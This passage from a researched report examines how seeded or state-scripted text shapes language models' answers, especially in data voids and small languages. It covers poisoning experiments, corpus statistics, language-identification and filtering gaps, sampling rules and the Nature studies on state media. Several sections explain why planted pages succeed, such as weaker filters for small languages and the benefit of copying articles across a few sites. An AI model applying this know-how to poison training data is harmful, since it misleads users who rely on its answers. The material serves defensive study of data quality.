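Tian and Rizoiu's second test used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on text that included 100 passages based on the posts. Across three training runs, the claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected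 versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The false story affected the model's answers even without a data void, but the passages made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than one story's share of an ordinary pretraining corpus.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued training existing models on text about selected facts, varying the proportion of false text from 10% to 100%. The models' preferences flipped abruptly, and common facts shifted more than specialised ones. The second result is the clearest evidence against the idea that obscurity always makes a fact easier to change. It may partly reflect the starting point, because a model that strongly prefers the true answer can shift further than one with a weak preference. The added text was also entirely about the selected facts, so even the common ones temporarily lost the protection of being common.

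Contradictions in the prompt show the opposite pattern, at least under some conditions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models answered a question and then read a document that contradicted their answer. They kept their answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. In one comparison, models dropped the correct director of a little-known film in favor of the document's answer 84.6% of the time. Under a different prompt, models almost always followed the document, however famous the fact was.

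### Effects on unrelated answers

Besides leading a model to adopt a planted claim, new text can also affect its answers about other things. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this effect "priming" in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They wrote 1,320 short texts around twelve keywords, including "vermilion", "Tajikistan" and "electrician", and trained models on one text at a time. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

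The researchers measured priming by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its original sentence before training. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, but very little when it was higher. The pattern held in three families of models and was already visible after training on a text three times, 20 steps apart.

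Sun and colleagues then rewrote 48 of the texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate explanations to make the keyword less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two model families, and the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence that surprise itself contributes to priming, though the researchers could not explain how.

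A keyword can be improbable even when there is no competing text. The name of a village's founder may be improbable because thousands of pages name someone else, or because nobody has written about the village. Sun and colleagues' score is also a ratio, so a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but still almost never appears. A surprising claim may therefore have small effects on other answers without becoming one that the model keeps giving when challenged.

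Contradictory text may also damage older knowledge. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports that GPT-2, an early small model, forgot more of what it knew as researchers trained it on 10, 100 and then 1,000 conflicting facts. Such damage might alert a developer, and planting an unopposed claim should cause less of it. But a broad test can miss even contradictory training. Tian and Rizoiu tested one model on 14,042 general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 4.39 percentage points after training on false capitals, and by almost as much after matching training on true ones.

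### The missing experiment

These results make it likely, but not certain, that seeded text has more effect in data voids. Krestnikov's experiments support the formula in small models, and Slocum and colleagues show that claims are harder to implant when they are improbable to the model. Neither experiment shows how well real pages in a large pretraining corpus prevent seeded text from changing what a model learns about an ordinary fact. There is also evidence that common facts can shift more than specialised ones, so the effect may not always be greatest where text is scarce.

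Several experiments come close to testing the effect of competing text. Krestnikov kept one correct solution per problem and added competing errors, but the errors were random and the subject was mathematics. *Layer of Truth* varied the share of false text after pretraining, so competing text decreased as false text increased. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) continued pretraining models on contradictory biographies of invented people and compared the result with training on conflict-free ones, mainly to study how models handle the conflict internally. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted preferences during pretraining itself, such as Pfizer over Moderna. Its product comparisons involved well-known companies, so it did not also test a data void.

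The missing experiment would hold the seeded text fixed and vary the competing text during pretraining. Researchers could invent several hundred villages and, for each village, write 250 varied documents naming its founder. They would also write 0, 5, 50, 250 or 5,000 documents per village naming a different founder. Assigning the names at random would keep either version from being more plausible on average. All the villages could share one corpus, so a single training run would cover every condition. Repeating the run with larger models would show whether the result depends on model size. After ordinary post-training, the researchers would ask about the founders in different ways and count refusals separately.

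If the seeded name's probability stayed the same regardless of how many documents competed with it, only the number of seeded pages would matter. If it followed the formula, the probability would still be 98% with five accurate pages. A much lower probability would mean that a little accurate text protects a subject more than its share of the corpus suggests.

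## How small languages are represented in training data

A village of 500 people is a data void in English because few people have written about it. Nearly every subject is a data void in most of the world's languages because so little text online is written in them. Companies that sell chatbots rarely publish their training corpora, so the best evidence of how much text each language has comes from open collections that researchers build from web crawls.

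### Words and documents per language

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) describes a collection of 5 billion documents in languages other than English, taken from 96 Common Crawl snapshots from summer 2013 to April 2024. The table shows a selection of its languages. The Faroese figures come from *FineWeb-2-fao* (2025), a separate release of the Faroese portion.

| Language | Words | Documents |
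|---|---|---|
| Russian | 588.6 billion | 699 million |
| German | 262.3 billion | 496 million |
| Hindi | 11.2 billion | 22 million |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 3 million |
| Swahili | 570 million | 1.2 million |
| Welsh | 523 million | 832,000 |
| Amharic | 240 million | 428,000 |
| Faroese | 95 million | 262,000 |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text it has. Icelandic has three times as many words in the collection as Swahili, although fewer than half a million people speak Icelandic and many tens of millions speak Swahili.

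Even Faroese has more training text than most languages. FineWeb2 counts each language-script pair separately, so Arabic in Latin letters and Arabic in Arabic letters are two entries. Of its 1,868 entries, only 474 have more than 1,000 documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which describes another large collection, classes just 155 of its 2,282 languages as high- or medium-resource.

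Newer collections are bigger, but the gap between languages remains. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports about 30 trillion tokens from 7.2 petabytes of web archives. Basque has 3.2 billion of these tokens, about twice as many as in FineWeb2 when counted the same way. English has 16 trillion, 5,000 times as many as Basque.

PDF files are another source. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models and datasets, extracted about 2.9 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs and released them in 2025 as FinePDFs. English makes up about 41% of the tokens. Only 66 of the 1,733 language-script entries have more than a billion tokens, and 755 have a million or fewer.

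### What share a thousand articles would have

Suppose someone publishes 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, a total of one million tokens. In a language that previously had 10 million tokens, the articles make up 9.1% of the new total. Added to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they make up 0.00001%.

A language with 10 million tokens is not an extreme case. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) presents 44,367 documents in Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung, three minority languages of Vietnam, totalling about 24 million tokens. Khmer has far more text elsewhere because it is the national language of Cambodia. In FineWeb2, 1,394 of the 1,868 entries, or about three-quarters, have no more than 1,000 documents. In each of these, the imagined articles would at least equal the number of existing documents if they passed the filters.

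The chance that the 1,000 articles change an answer should depend on how many other documents cover the same subject, as the previous section explained, rather than on their 9.1% share of the language's text. If they are all about a local politician whom nothing else in the language mentions, they have no competing text in that language, whereas articles about the life of Jesus may have a great deal. The model's English training data may also cover the politician, and the next section discusses how far knowledge carries over between languages.

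### Scripture, encyclopaedias and machine translation

For many small languages, most of the training text is religious. Penedo and colleagues listed the websites that supplied the most documents across low-resource languages and marked those belonging to Bible publishers or to Wikipedia and its sister projects. In 1,320 of the 1,868 entries, such sites supplied more than half of the documents, and most of what they supplied was Bible content. Oepen and colleagues found the same pattern in HPLT 3.0, where biblical sites supplied more than half of the documents in up to 25 languages, many of them African.

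Part of this comes from how collectors sort web pages. They use a language identifier, a program that guesses which language a text is in, and it can only recognise languages it was trained on. For many languages, the only clean training examples come from Bible translations. An identifier trained only on scripture in a language probably recognises other scripture best and may miss a football report, so the web may be somewhat more varied than the collections.

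A corpus of scripture leaves almost as much opportunity for someone planting text as no corpus at all. A model can learn the grammar and much of the vocabulary from it, which helps the model learn from later pages, but the corpus contains nothing about vaccines, elections or the founding of a village.

Wikipedia's share of a language's documents depends heavily on how collectors remove repeated text. More than 20 languages got at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia in HPLT 2.0, but only seven did in HPLT 3.0. Oepen and colleagues think that HPLT 2.0 contained the same Wikipedia pages several times because it removed duplicates only within each crawl. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) puts the Somali part of HPLT 2.0 at about 505 million tokens and reports that 17.3% of this supposedly cleaned text consisted of exact duplicates.

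Machine translation is harder to measure. The best-known study, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and found that 57.1% belonged to groups of translations in at least three languages. Sentences with versions in many languages were of lower quality, from which the researchers inferred that machines had produced most of them. The collection contained only sentences that had a translation, so the 57.1% is not a share of the whole web, though people sometimes quote it as one. More importantly for data voids, the study found that text machine-translated into many languages made up a large part of everything online in the lower-resource languages. Much of it seemed to come from low-quality English pages translated in bulk, perhaps for advertising revenue.

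Later checks do not show whether the share has risen or fallen. For HPLT 3.0, fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages and marked texts as unnatural if they were lists of search keywords, mostly boilerplate, or very obvious machine translation. They marked between 0% and 5% of the Yoruba texts as unnatural, and between 24% and 30% of the Czech texts. However, the category combines several faults, and readers may miss good machine translation because it is no longer obvious. Readers also disagreed about what counts as unnatural. One Czech reader marked 34% of texts and another marked 1%.

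Developers now also produce translated text on purpose. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from the same 155 million English documents. It is the largest open pretraining corpus for many of Europe's smaller languages. It greatly increases the amount of text in these languages but adds little information that an English corpus lacks, because a village that none of the English documents mention is still missing after translation. A false claim in one of the English documents can also reappear in all 36 languages, and a program that removes duplicates one language at a time would not detect the copies.

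### Misidentified languages

Some of the text is not in the language on its label. In the classic audit, *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues asked volunteers to read samples from 205 corpora in five widely used collections. At least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The worst problems were in lower-resource languages. Volunteers could often see that something was wrong with the text even when they didn't speak the language.

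Such errors are so common because small languages are rare on the web. Let x be the share of web documents that are really in a given language, r the share of those that the identifier finds, and f the share of other documents that it wrongly assigns to the language. Penedo and colleagues use this formula for precision, the share of the resulting corpus that is in the right language:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

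If 1,000 of a billion documents are in a small language, a language identifier that finds all 1,000 but wrongly includes one in 10,000 of the rest adds about 100,000 wrong documents. Its precision is then about 1%. The same error rate would hardly matter for German, because far more of the documents would be in German.

Penedo and colleagues noticed the problem when their identifier labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language of Ghana with around a million native speakers and little presence online. Most of the text turned out to be English and German. They had expected their next filter to remove it, since that filter kept only documents containing at least two of the language's stopwords (very common words, like "the" in English). But they had compiled the Dagbani list from Wikipedia, where editors of small editions often copy English articles to translate later. The list was therefore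 full of English words, and English pages passed the filter. After the researchers removed the English articles and recompiled the list, the filter rejected more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

They then checked about 1,900 languages with lists of words that are common in one language and rare in all others. In roughly a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained no such word. Filtering with the lists helped in some cases, as native speakers found when they read 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

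| Language | In the right language before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Gilaki, spoken in northern Iran | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% |

FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic, but if the audited precision holds for the released collection, only about 100,000 of them are actually in Moroccan Arabic. The language identifier could not distinguish it from other varieties of Arabic because the identifier's training examples represented Moroccan Arabic poorly.

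Other entries in the statistics of several collections are doubtful. FineWeb2 has 506 million words of Middle High German, a form of German that people stopped writing about 500 years ago. That is nearly as many as it has for Swahili, so much of the text is probably mislabelled. FinePDFs lists 6.03 billion tokens of Dagbani and 4.98 billion of Gilaki, both more than its 4.40 billion for Latvian. Hugging Face does not comment on these figures, but it used the same identifier as FineWeb2 and no stopword filter, so the earlier mislabelling has probably returned. In HPLT 3.0, 66% to 75% of the sampled Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. The figure was 19% to 31% for Asturian, which the identifier confuses with Spanish. It was 4% to 11% for Yoruba and at most 4% for most of the other languages.

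These results are better than those for the worst corpora in the 2022 audit, but a direct comparison would be unfair. Kreutzer and colleagues mostly judged sentences, while the speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 judged whole documents. The HPLT 3.0 check also covered only languages with available volunteers, which the smallest languages seldom have.

Mislabeling other text as a small language makes that language's data void look fuller than it is. A developer who sees six billion tokens labeled as Dagbani may conclude that the language needs no special attention, even though a few hundred planted pages could be a substantial part of the text that is actually in Dagbani.

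### Why filters catch less in small languages

Filters are also meant to keep out bad text, but they protect small languages less. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open language model from Switzerland, describes how its developers reduced FineWeb2 to a manageable size. For 20 high-resource languages, they ranked documents by quality and kept the top 10% or 33%. For all the others, they chose documents at random. A planted page in Danish therefore had to score well to be kept, while one in Estonian had the same chance as any other Estonian page. Korean was also sampled at random, although it had 58 million documents. Hugging Face applied a quality filter to FinePDFs only for English.

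Building a filter for a new language is difficult. Rules that work in English, such as a maximum average word length, fail in languages with much longer words. Penedo and colleagues adapted the rules automatically using statistics from each language's Wikipedia, or from the language identifier's training text where there was no Wikipedia. To find out whether a rule helps, researchers train a model on the filtered text and test it, which requires enough text and a decent test. Penedo and colleagues could do this for nine languages while designing the filters and for five more afterwards. For the remaining 1,850 or so entries, they had to assume that the same method works.

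Strict filters also remove good text. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) examined French-based creole documents that FineWeb2's filters had removed, and found that most were in the right language or a closely related one. Penedo and colleagues had the same problem with Nigerian Pidgin, which shares so much vocabulary with English that its list of distinctive words was too short. They recovered documents whose web addresses contained terms such as "naija", "pidgin" or ".ng". This was a sensible fix, but it means a page can stay in the collection because of its address.

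These filters look for the wrong language, repetition, gibberish and odd punctuation, but none of them checks whether a claim is true. A false story in fluent Dagbani would pass every test that the real Dagbani pages pass, and would look much better than the English pages around it. A false story in fluent German would pass the same tests, but it would also have to compete for a place in the top third.

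### Temperature sampling

If a developer trained on each language in proportion to its text, a model would see Basque about once in every 9,000 tokens and would probably write it badly. Most developers of multilingual models therefore use temperature sampling, a rule that shows a model small languages more often than their share of the corpus. Let q_i be the share of language i and a an exponent between 0 and 1. The share of training that the language receives, p_i, is proportional to q_i raised to the power a:

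p_i = q_i^a / (q_1^a + q_2^a + … + q_n^a)

An exponent of 1 keeps every language's original share, and an exponent of 0 gives all languages the same amount. The developers of Google's mT5, an influential multilingual model, chose 0.3. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a compact model for classifying and comparing texts in 46 languages. The model's developers used a milder exponent of 0.5 for the non-English languages, giving each a share proportional to the square root of its available tokens.

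In a corpus of one trillion tokens in two languages, a language with a 0.01% share, about that of Basque in HPLT 3.0, has 100 million tokens. With an exponent of 0.3, its weight is 0.0001^0.3, or 0.063, and the weight of the large language is almost exactly 1. The small language's share of training is therefore 0.063 divided by 1.063, or about 5.9%. If training lasts for one trillion tokens, 59 billion must come from the small language's 100 million, so each document appears about 590 times.

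| Exponent | Small language's share of training | Times the model reads each document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 5.9% | about 590 |
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 |

Adding languages to the corpus lowers each existing language's percentage of the training but doesn't change the ratio between any two. When the exponent is 0.3, a language with a ten-thousandth as much text as another still receives 6.3% as much training.

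Temperature sampling repeats planted and genuine text in the same language equally, so it does not favour either. If planted articles make up 9.1% of the available text in a language, they also make up 9.1% of the training text in that language. But repetition means a model could be trained on a single article several hundred times, more than the small models described earlier needed to learn an obscure fact. Training 590 times on one page still teaches a model much less than training once on each of 590 different pages, because models learn more from varied wording.

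Planting articles in a small language also displaces some of the training on its existing text. If the articles increase the language's text by 10%, a sampling exponent of 0.3 gives the language only about 3% more training, so the model trains on each older document about 6% fewer times.

Repeating a small language's text during training also repeats any text mislabelled as that language. An English page in the Dagbani corpus is repeated as often as a real Dagbani page, and it takes up training that developers intended for Dagbani.

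### Caps on repetition

A model trained on the same pages 590 times would start to memorise them and gain little else, so developers need to limit repetition. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) proposed an explicit limit in *UniMax*. The developer sets a maximum number of passes over any language's text, then divides the training budget equally among the languages, starting with the smallest. If an equal share would exceed that maximum for a language, it gets only the maximum, and the remaining languages split the rest equally.

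In the two-language example, each language would initially be allotted 500 billion tokens. With a limit of four passes, the small language can use only 400 million, and the other 999.6 billion go to the large one. The small language makes up 0.04% of the training tokens, compared with 5.9% under temperature sampling alone.

A cap of four passes per page sharply limits how often a model trains on one planted page, but not how many pages someone can plant. If someone writes 100 versions of a story, the model may train on that story up to 400 times. In a language that has reached its cap, adding a new page doesn't reduce the number of passes over older pages, and the new page gets four passes of its own.

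Other projects limit the number of documents per language instead of the number of passes. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, drew on web pages and PDFs in more than 2,000 languages. It took at most 50,000 documents per language, choosing at random where there were more. If someone plants 1,000 articles among 500 million German documents, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about one in ten. In a language with only 20,000 documents, the sample would include all 1,000.

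The number of times a document is repeated in training can also depend on how often it appeared on the web. FineWeb2 keeps one copy of each group of near-identical documents but records the group's size, which Penedo and colleagues use to decide how many times the surviving copy should appear in training. Documents from groups whose size suggests good quality appear up to ten times. In most of the languages they checked, pages that had appeared only once or very many times were of lower quality than those in between. A seeder may therefore gain more from copying an article onto a handful of sites than deduplication alone would suggest, but gains nothing from copying it onto thousands.

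### Wikipedias with very few writers

When a language has little text, one energetic person can supply a large part of it. Much of the Mauritian Creole in the *KréyoLID* documents came from a single language activist. Such work is good for the language, but a model trained on it can learn one person's spelling, interests and mistakes as if they were typical of Mauritian Creole. This is most likely to happen on Wikipedia, because anyone can edit it and developers use it both as training text and, as with Dagbani, to build their filters.

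The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia is the most thoroughly described case. Judah (2025), in MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, reports that Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over the edition and deleted most of it. People who did not speak the language had written nearly all the articles, many with machine translation. One article listed Canada's population as 41. Wehr suspected that only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed. Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, later agreed to close the edition.

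Inuktitut, a related language of northern Canada, has a similar problem. MIT Technology Review estimated that over two-thirds of Inuktitut pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The Inuktitut figure deserves more trust because it comes from an audit of the pages, while the African figures come from the volunteers' impressions.

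The Scots edition of Wikipedia became unreliable without machine translation. In August 2020 the Guardian's *Shock an aw* reported that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had created or edited tens of thousands of its articles, starting at age 12. He meant well, but had largely written English with Scots-looking spellings and words from a dictionary. For seven years, few Scots speakers read the edition closely enough to object, even though well over a million people say they speak the language.

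Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias by number of articles, with about six million. Lsjbot, a program written by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, generated most of them from databases of species and places. The articles are generally grammatical and many are accurate, but they follow a few templates. Yet Cebuano is not among the 80 largest languages in the FineWeb2 dataset. The dataset's filters require at least 50 words and remove near-identical documents, so they may have excluded many of the articles. An article count can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a model could learn from a Wikipedia edition.

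None of these people intended to influence AI systems, and most didn't intend to mislead anyone, so their articles are not seeded text. Croatian Wikipedia, however, was deliberately captured for political ends. In *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia* (2021), a report for the Wikimedia Foundation, an outside expert concluded that a group of administrators and editors had controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020. They had promoted far-right views, played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and driven out or blocked editors who objected.

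Yet Croatian is not a small language in these collections. FineWeb2 has 6.6 billion words of it in 6.2 million documents. The Croatian Wikipedia had around 200,000 articles, equal to about 3% of that document count. The group controlled the most visible source on a few subjects, but never most Croatian text. Readers, and possibly models, treat that source as more reliable than an ordinary page.

### From bad pages to bad models

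There is strong evidence that these Wikipedia pages contain bad text, since anyone can read the old versions and speakers have checked many of them. There is also good evidence that such text reaches training data. Google trained multilingual BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on the Scots and Cebuano editions and about a hundred others. The Dagbani case is stronger evidence, because Penedo and colleagues traced a fault in a training corpus to English text in small Wikipedias, and the fault almost disappeared when they cleaned those pages.

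There is much less evidence of how the pages affect a model's answers. Judah describes a plausible loop in which poor translations enter Wikipedia, models learn from them, and people then use the models to write more poor articles. His reporting is based on interviews and the pages themselves. To show that the loop occurs, researchers would need to train one model with the bad pages and another without them, then ask both the same questions.

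Penedo and colleagues tested how confident the language identifier should be before a document is kept. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on the same language at different settings and combined several tests into a score on which zero means random guessing. For Swahili, the score was 8.8% with all the documents, 10.9% after they removed the least certain 64%, and 11.6% after they removed 70%. The removed documents must have been doing some harm, or at least taking the place of better ones. For Hindi, removing 5% or 10% raised the score only from 9.7% to 9.8%, and removing half lowered it to 8.7%. These tests measure general ability, such as choosing a sensible ending to a story, so they would not show whether a model had learned a specific false claim, such as that Canada has 41 inhabitants.

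Poor output in a small language can have other causes. Greenlandic builds long words out of many parts, and methods designed for English may split them badly. *Tokenization on Trial* (Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of splitting words for translation between Greenlandic and Danish. For this, the researchers had to build the first partly hand-aligned collection of parallel texts for the pair. One method handled unfamiliar words well and kept the boundaries between word parts, but this did not directly lead to better translations. A chatbot may write bad Greenlandic because it learned from bad articles or because it had too few good ones.

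## How the text available in a language shapes answers in it

A language can have hundreds of millions of web pages and still have data voids. If a government tells newspapers what to print about its leaders and deletes what critics write, independent text about those leaders is scarce, even if people publish a lot about other subjects. A model's training data in that language then includes little text that competes with the government's on the subjects the government cares about most.

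The most detailed evidence that this affects chatbots comes from six linked studies that Nature published in 2026. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced text from the Chinese state through a training corpus and into the answers of commercial models, then looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

### State-scripted articles in a Chinese corpus

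The researchers compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl's archives. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

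Two documents counted as a match when they shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

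Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news website, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages repeated passages rather than whole articles.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but they identified the matches by shared wording and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1, which is the fairer comparison.

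The researchers could not search the corpora behind commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorised. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and counted near-exact completions. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models had trained on such text. The test does not measure how much of the text they had seen, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that recur often. A model can also complete a slogan without giving it as an answer to a question.

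### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news and another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, with similar topics, dates and lengths. They trained a third on random CulturaX documents that matched neither collection. They then gave each version the same instruction training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the base model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

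After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, though less so, which means part of the effect comes from ordinary Chinese web text. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is therefore a better measure of what scripting adds.

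The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, but some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 random CulturaX documents. After training on 64,000 unscripted news articles, the model answered no and described a hybrid system. After training on 64,000 scripted ones, it described China as a democratic country.

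One of Nature's reviewers objected that this experiment barely resembles commercial training, because the added text was nearly all propaganda, whereas a real corpus mixes propaganda with neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues agreed that the result is only suggestive, but answered that state-coordinated text makes up a fairly large share of CulturaX's text on sensitive subjects. They also noted that they trained their models on English instructions after the scripted news, so propaganda was not the last text in training. Still, the scripted articles came late in training, and models tend to retain recent text better. The experiments that planted false claims in a finished assistant had the same weakness.

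### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, chose the more favourable one. For 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the difference was largely specific to questions about China.

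The researchers repeated the test on four models, using a language model as the judge:

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company, the larger model had the bigger gap. Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons.

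The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users. They took 822 queries that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In a sample of those, nearly half of the users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and about 30% wanted information or an opinion.

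A developer's decisions can matter more than the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts, and the gap appeared in both English and Chinese.

The published audits date from November 2023 to February 2025 and cover models that developers have since replaced. Waight and colleagues report that their project website has replications of the memorisation test, the Chinese-English audit and the comparison of countries, using models that were current when the paper came out. The percentages above describe the older models and are not estimates for current chatbots.

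### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Iceland, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. In such a language, the country's own media can supply much of the text about its politics. The researchers asked the four models in the table about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They used 4,941 prompts, or about 134 per country.

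The less free a country's press, as rated by Reporters Without Borders, the more often the models' answer in the national language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the OpenAI models were sometimes harsher in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about named leaders. It largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, so it is unlikely to arise because answers about politics are more polite in some languages.

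The result mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two least free categories, and those countries differ from Sweden or Estonia in many ways besides their press. For example, people there may praise their government online out of conviction or caution, without following a script. The researchers also left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. The test required this, but it excluded many of the languages with the least text, so the study provides little evidence about the places where data voids are most common.

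### How censorship creates a void

Chinese is a high-resource language, but it lacks independent text on certain subjects. The Chinese government scripts articles that give its own version of events and censors critics. Suppose that 100 scripted pages give one version of an event and 300 independent pages give another. If documents count equally, the formula described earlier gives the scripted version a probability of 25%. If censors delete 270 of the independent pages, the probability rises to 77%. To reach the same figure without deleting anything, the government would have to publish another 900 pages.

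Censorship cannot remove everything, because almost three in ten Chinese speakers live outside mainland China. Even for the keyword with the highest rate, about three-quarters of the CulturaX documents did not match the scripted or app articles. Some of the unmatched documents are probably not independent of the state either, because Waight and colleagues captured only part of its direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects, such as writers repeating official phrases on their own initiative.

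Differences in funding can widen the gap further. State outlets rarely depend on subscriptions, so they often leave their articles free to read, and crawlers can collect them. Many independent publishers charge readers, and some, such as the New York Times, are suing AI companies to keep their work out of training data.

The Chinese government wrote the scripted articles for newspaper readers, so they are not seeded text in the sense used here. Waight and colleagues think any influence on language models has so far been indirect and unintended, but they worry that governments will now notice the opportunity.

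They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Consistent phrasing seems to conflict with the finding that models learn more from varied wording. But hundreds of thousands of different articles can repeat the same slogans, which gives a model both repetition and variety.

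### When content crosses between languages

A government's control over most of the text in one language matters more because models draw only partly on text in other languages when answering in it. Training on Chinese text can still change a model's answers in English, because the model uses largely the same parameters for all languages. Shared vocabulary is one way such changes spread. Simplified Chinese and Japanese write "China" with the same two characters, so when training changes which words the model predicts after those characters in Chinese, its predictions in Japanese can change too.

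The Llama experiment fits this account. After training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the model also became more favourable to the Chinese government in other languages. The change was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, which is also the order in which these languages share tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted as well. Since simplified and traditional Chinese are written forms of one language, shared grammar and set phrases could account for some of the transfer. Waight and colleagues cite Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), who found that overlapping vocabulary was a key predictor of whether a model answers factual questions consistently across languages.

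English can also serve as an internal pivot (Wendler and colleagues, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024, cited in Waight and colleagues). In models trained mostly on English, the middle stages appear to represent content in a form close to English, and the final stages turn it into the language of the answer. A model can then use what it learned from English pages to answer in a language that has no pages on the subject.

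A smaller test in the supplement to Waight and colleagues' paper shows how much English content may influence answers in other languages. They collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries on the age at which children should receive particular vaccine doses. They then asked three models for the right age in each country's main language, without naming the country. All three models gave the American schedule most often. Even where a country's official age differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 50.8% to 68.8% of the time.

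National recommendations appeared more often when most of a language's speakers lived in one country. For vaccine doses whose official national age differs from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national age an estimated 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% for a country with 98%. A parent who asks in Georgian or Icelandic probably wants the local schedule but is more likely to get the American one. The American ages are real recommendations that nobody planted, and the model gives them because far more text repeats them.

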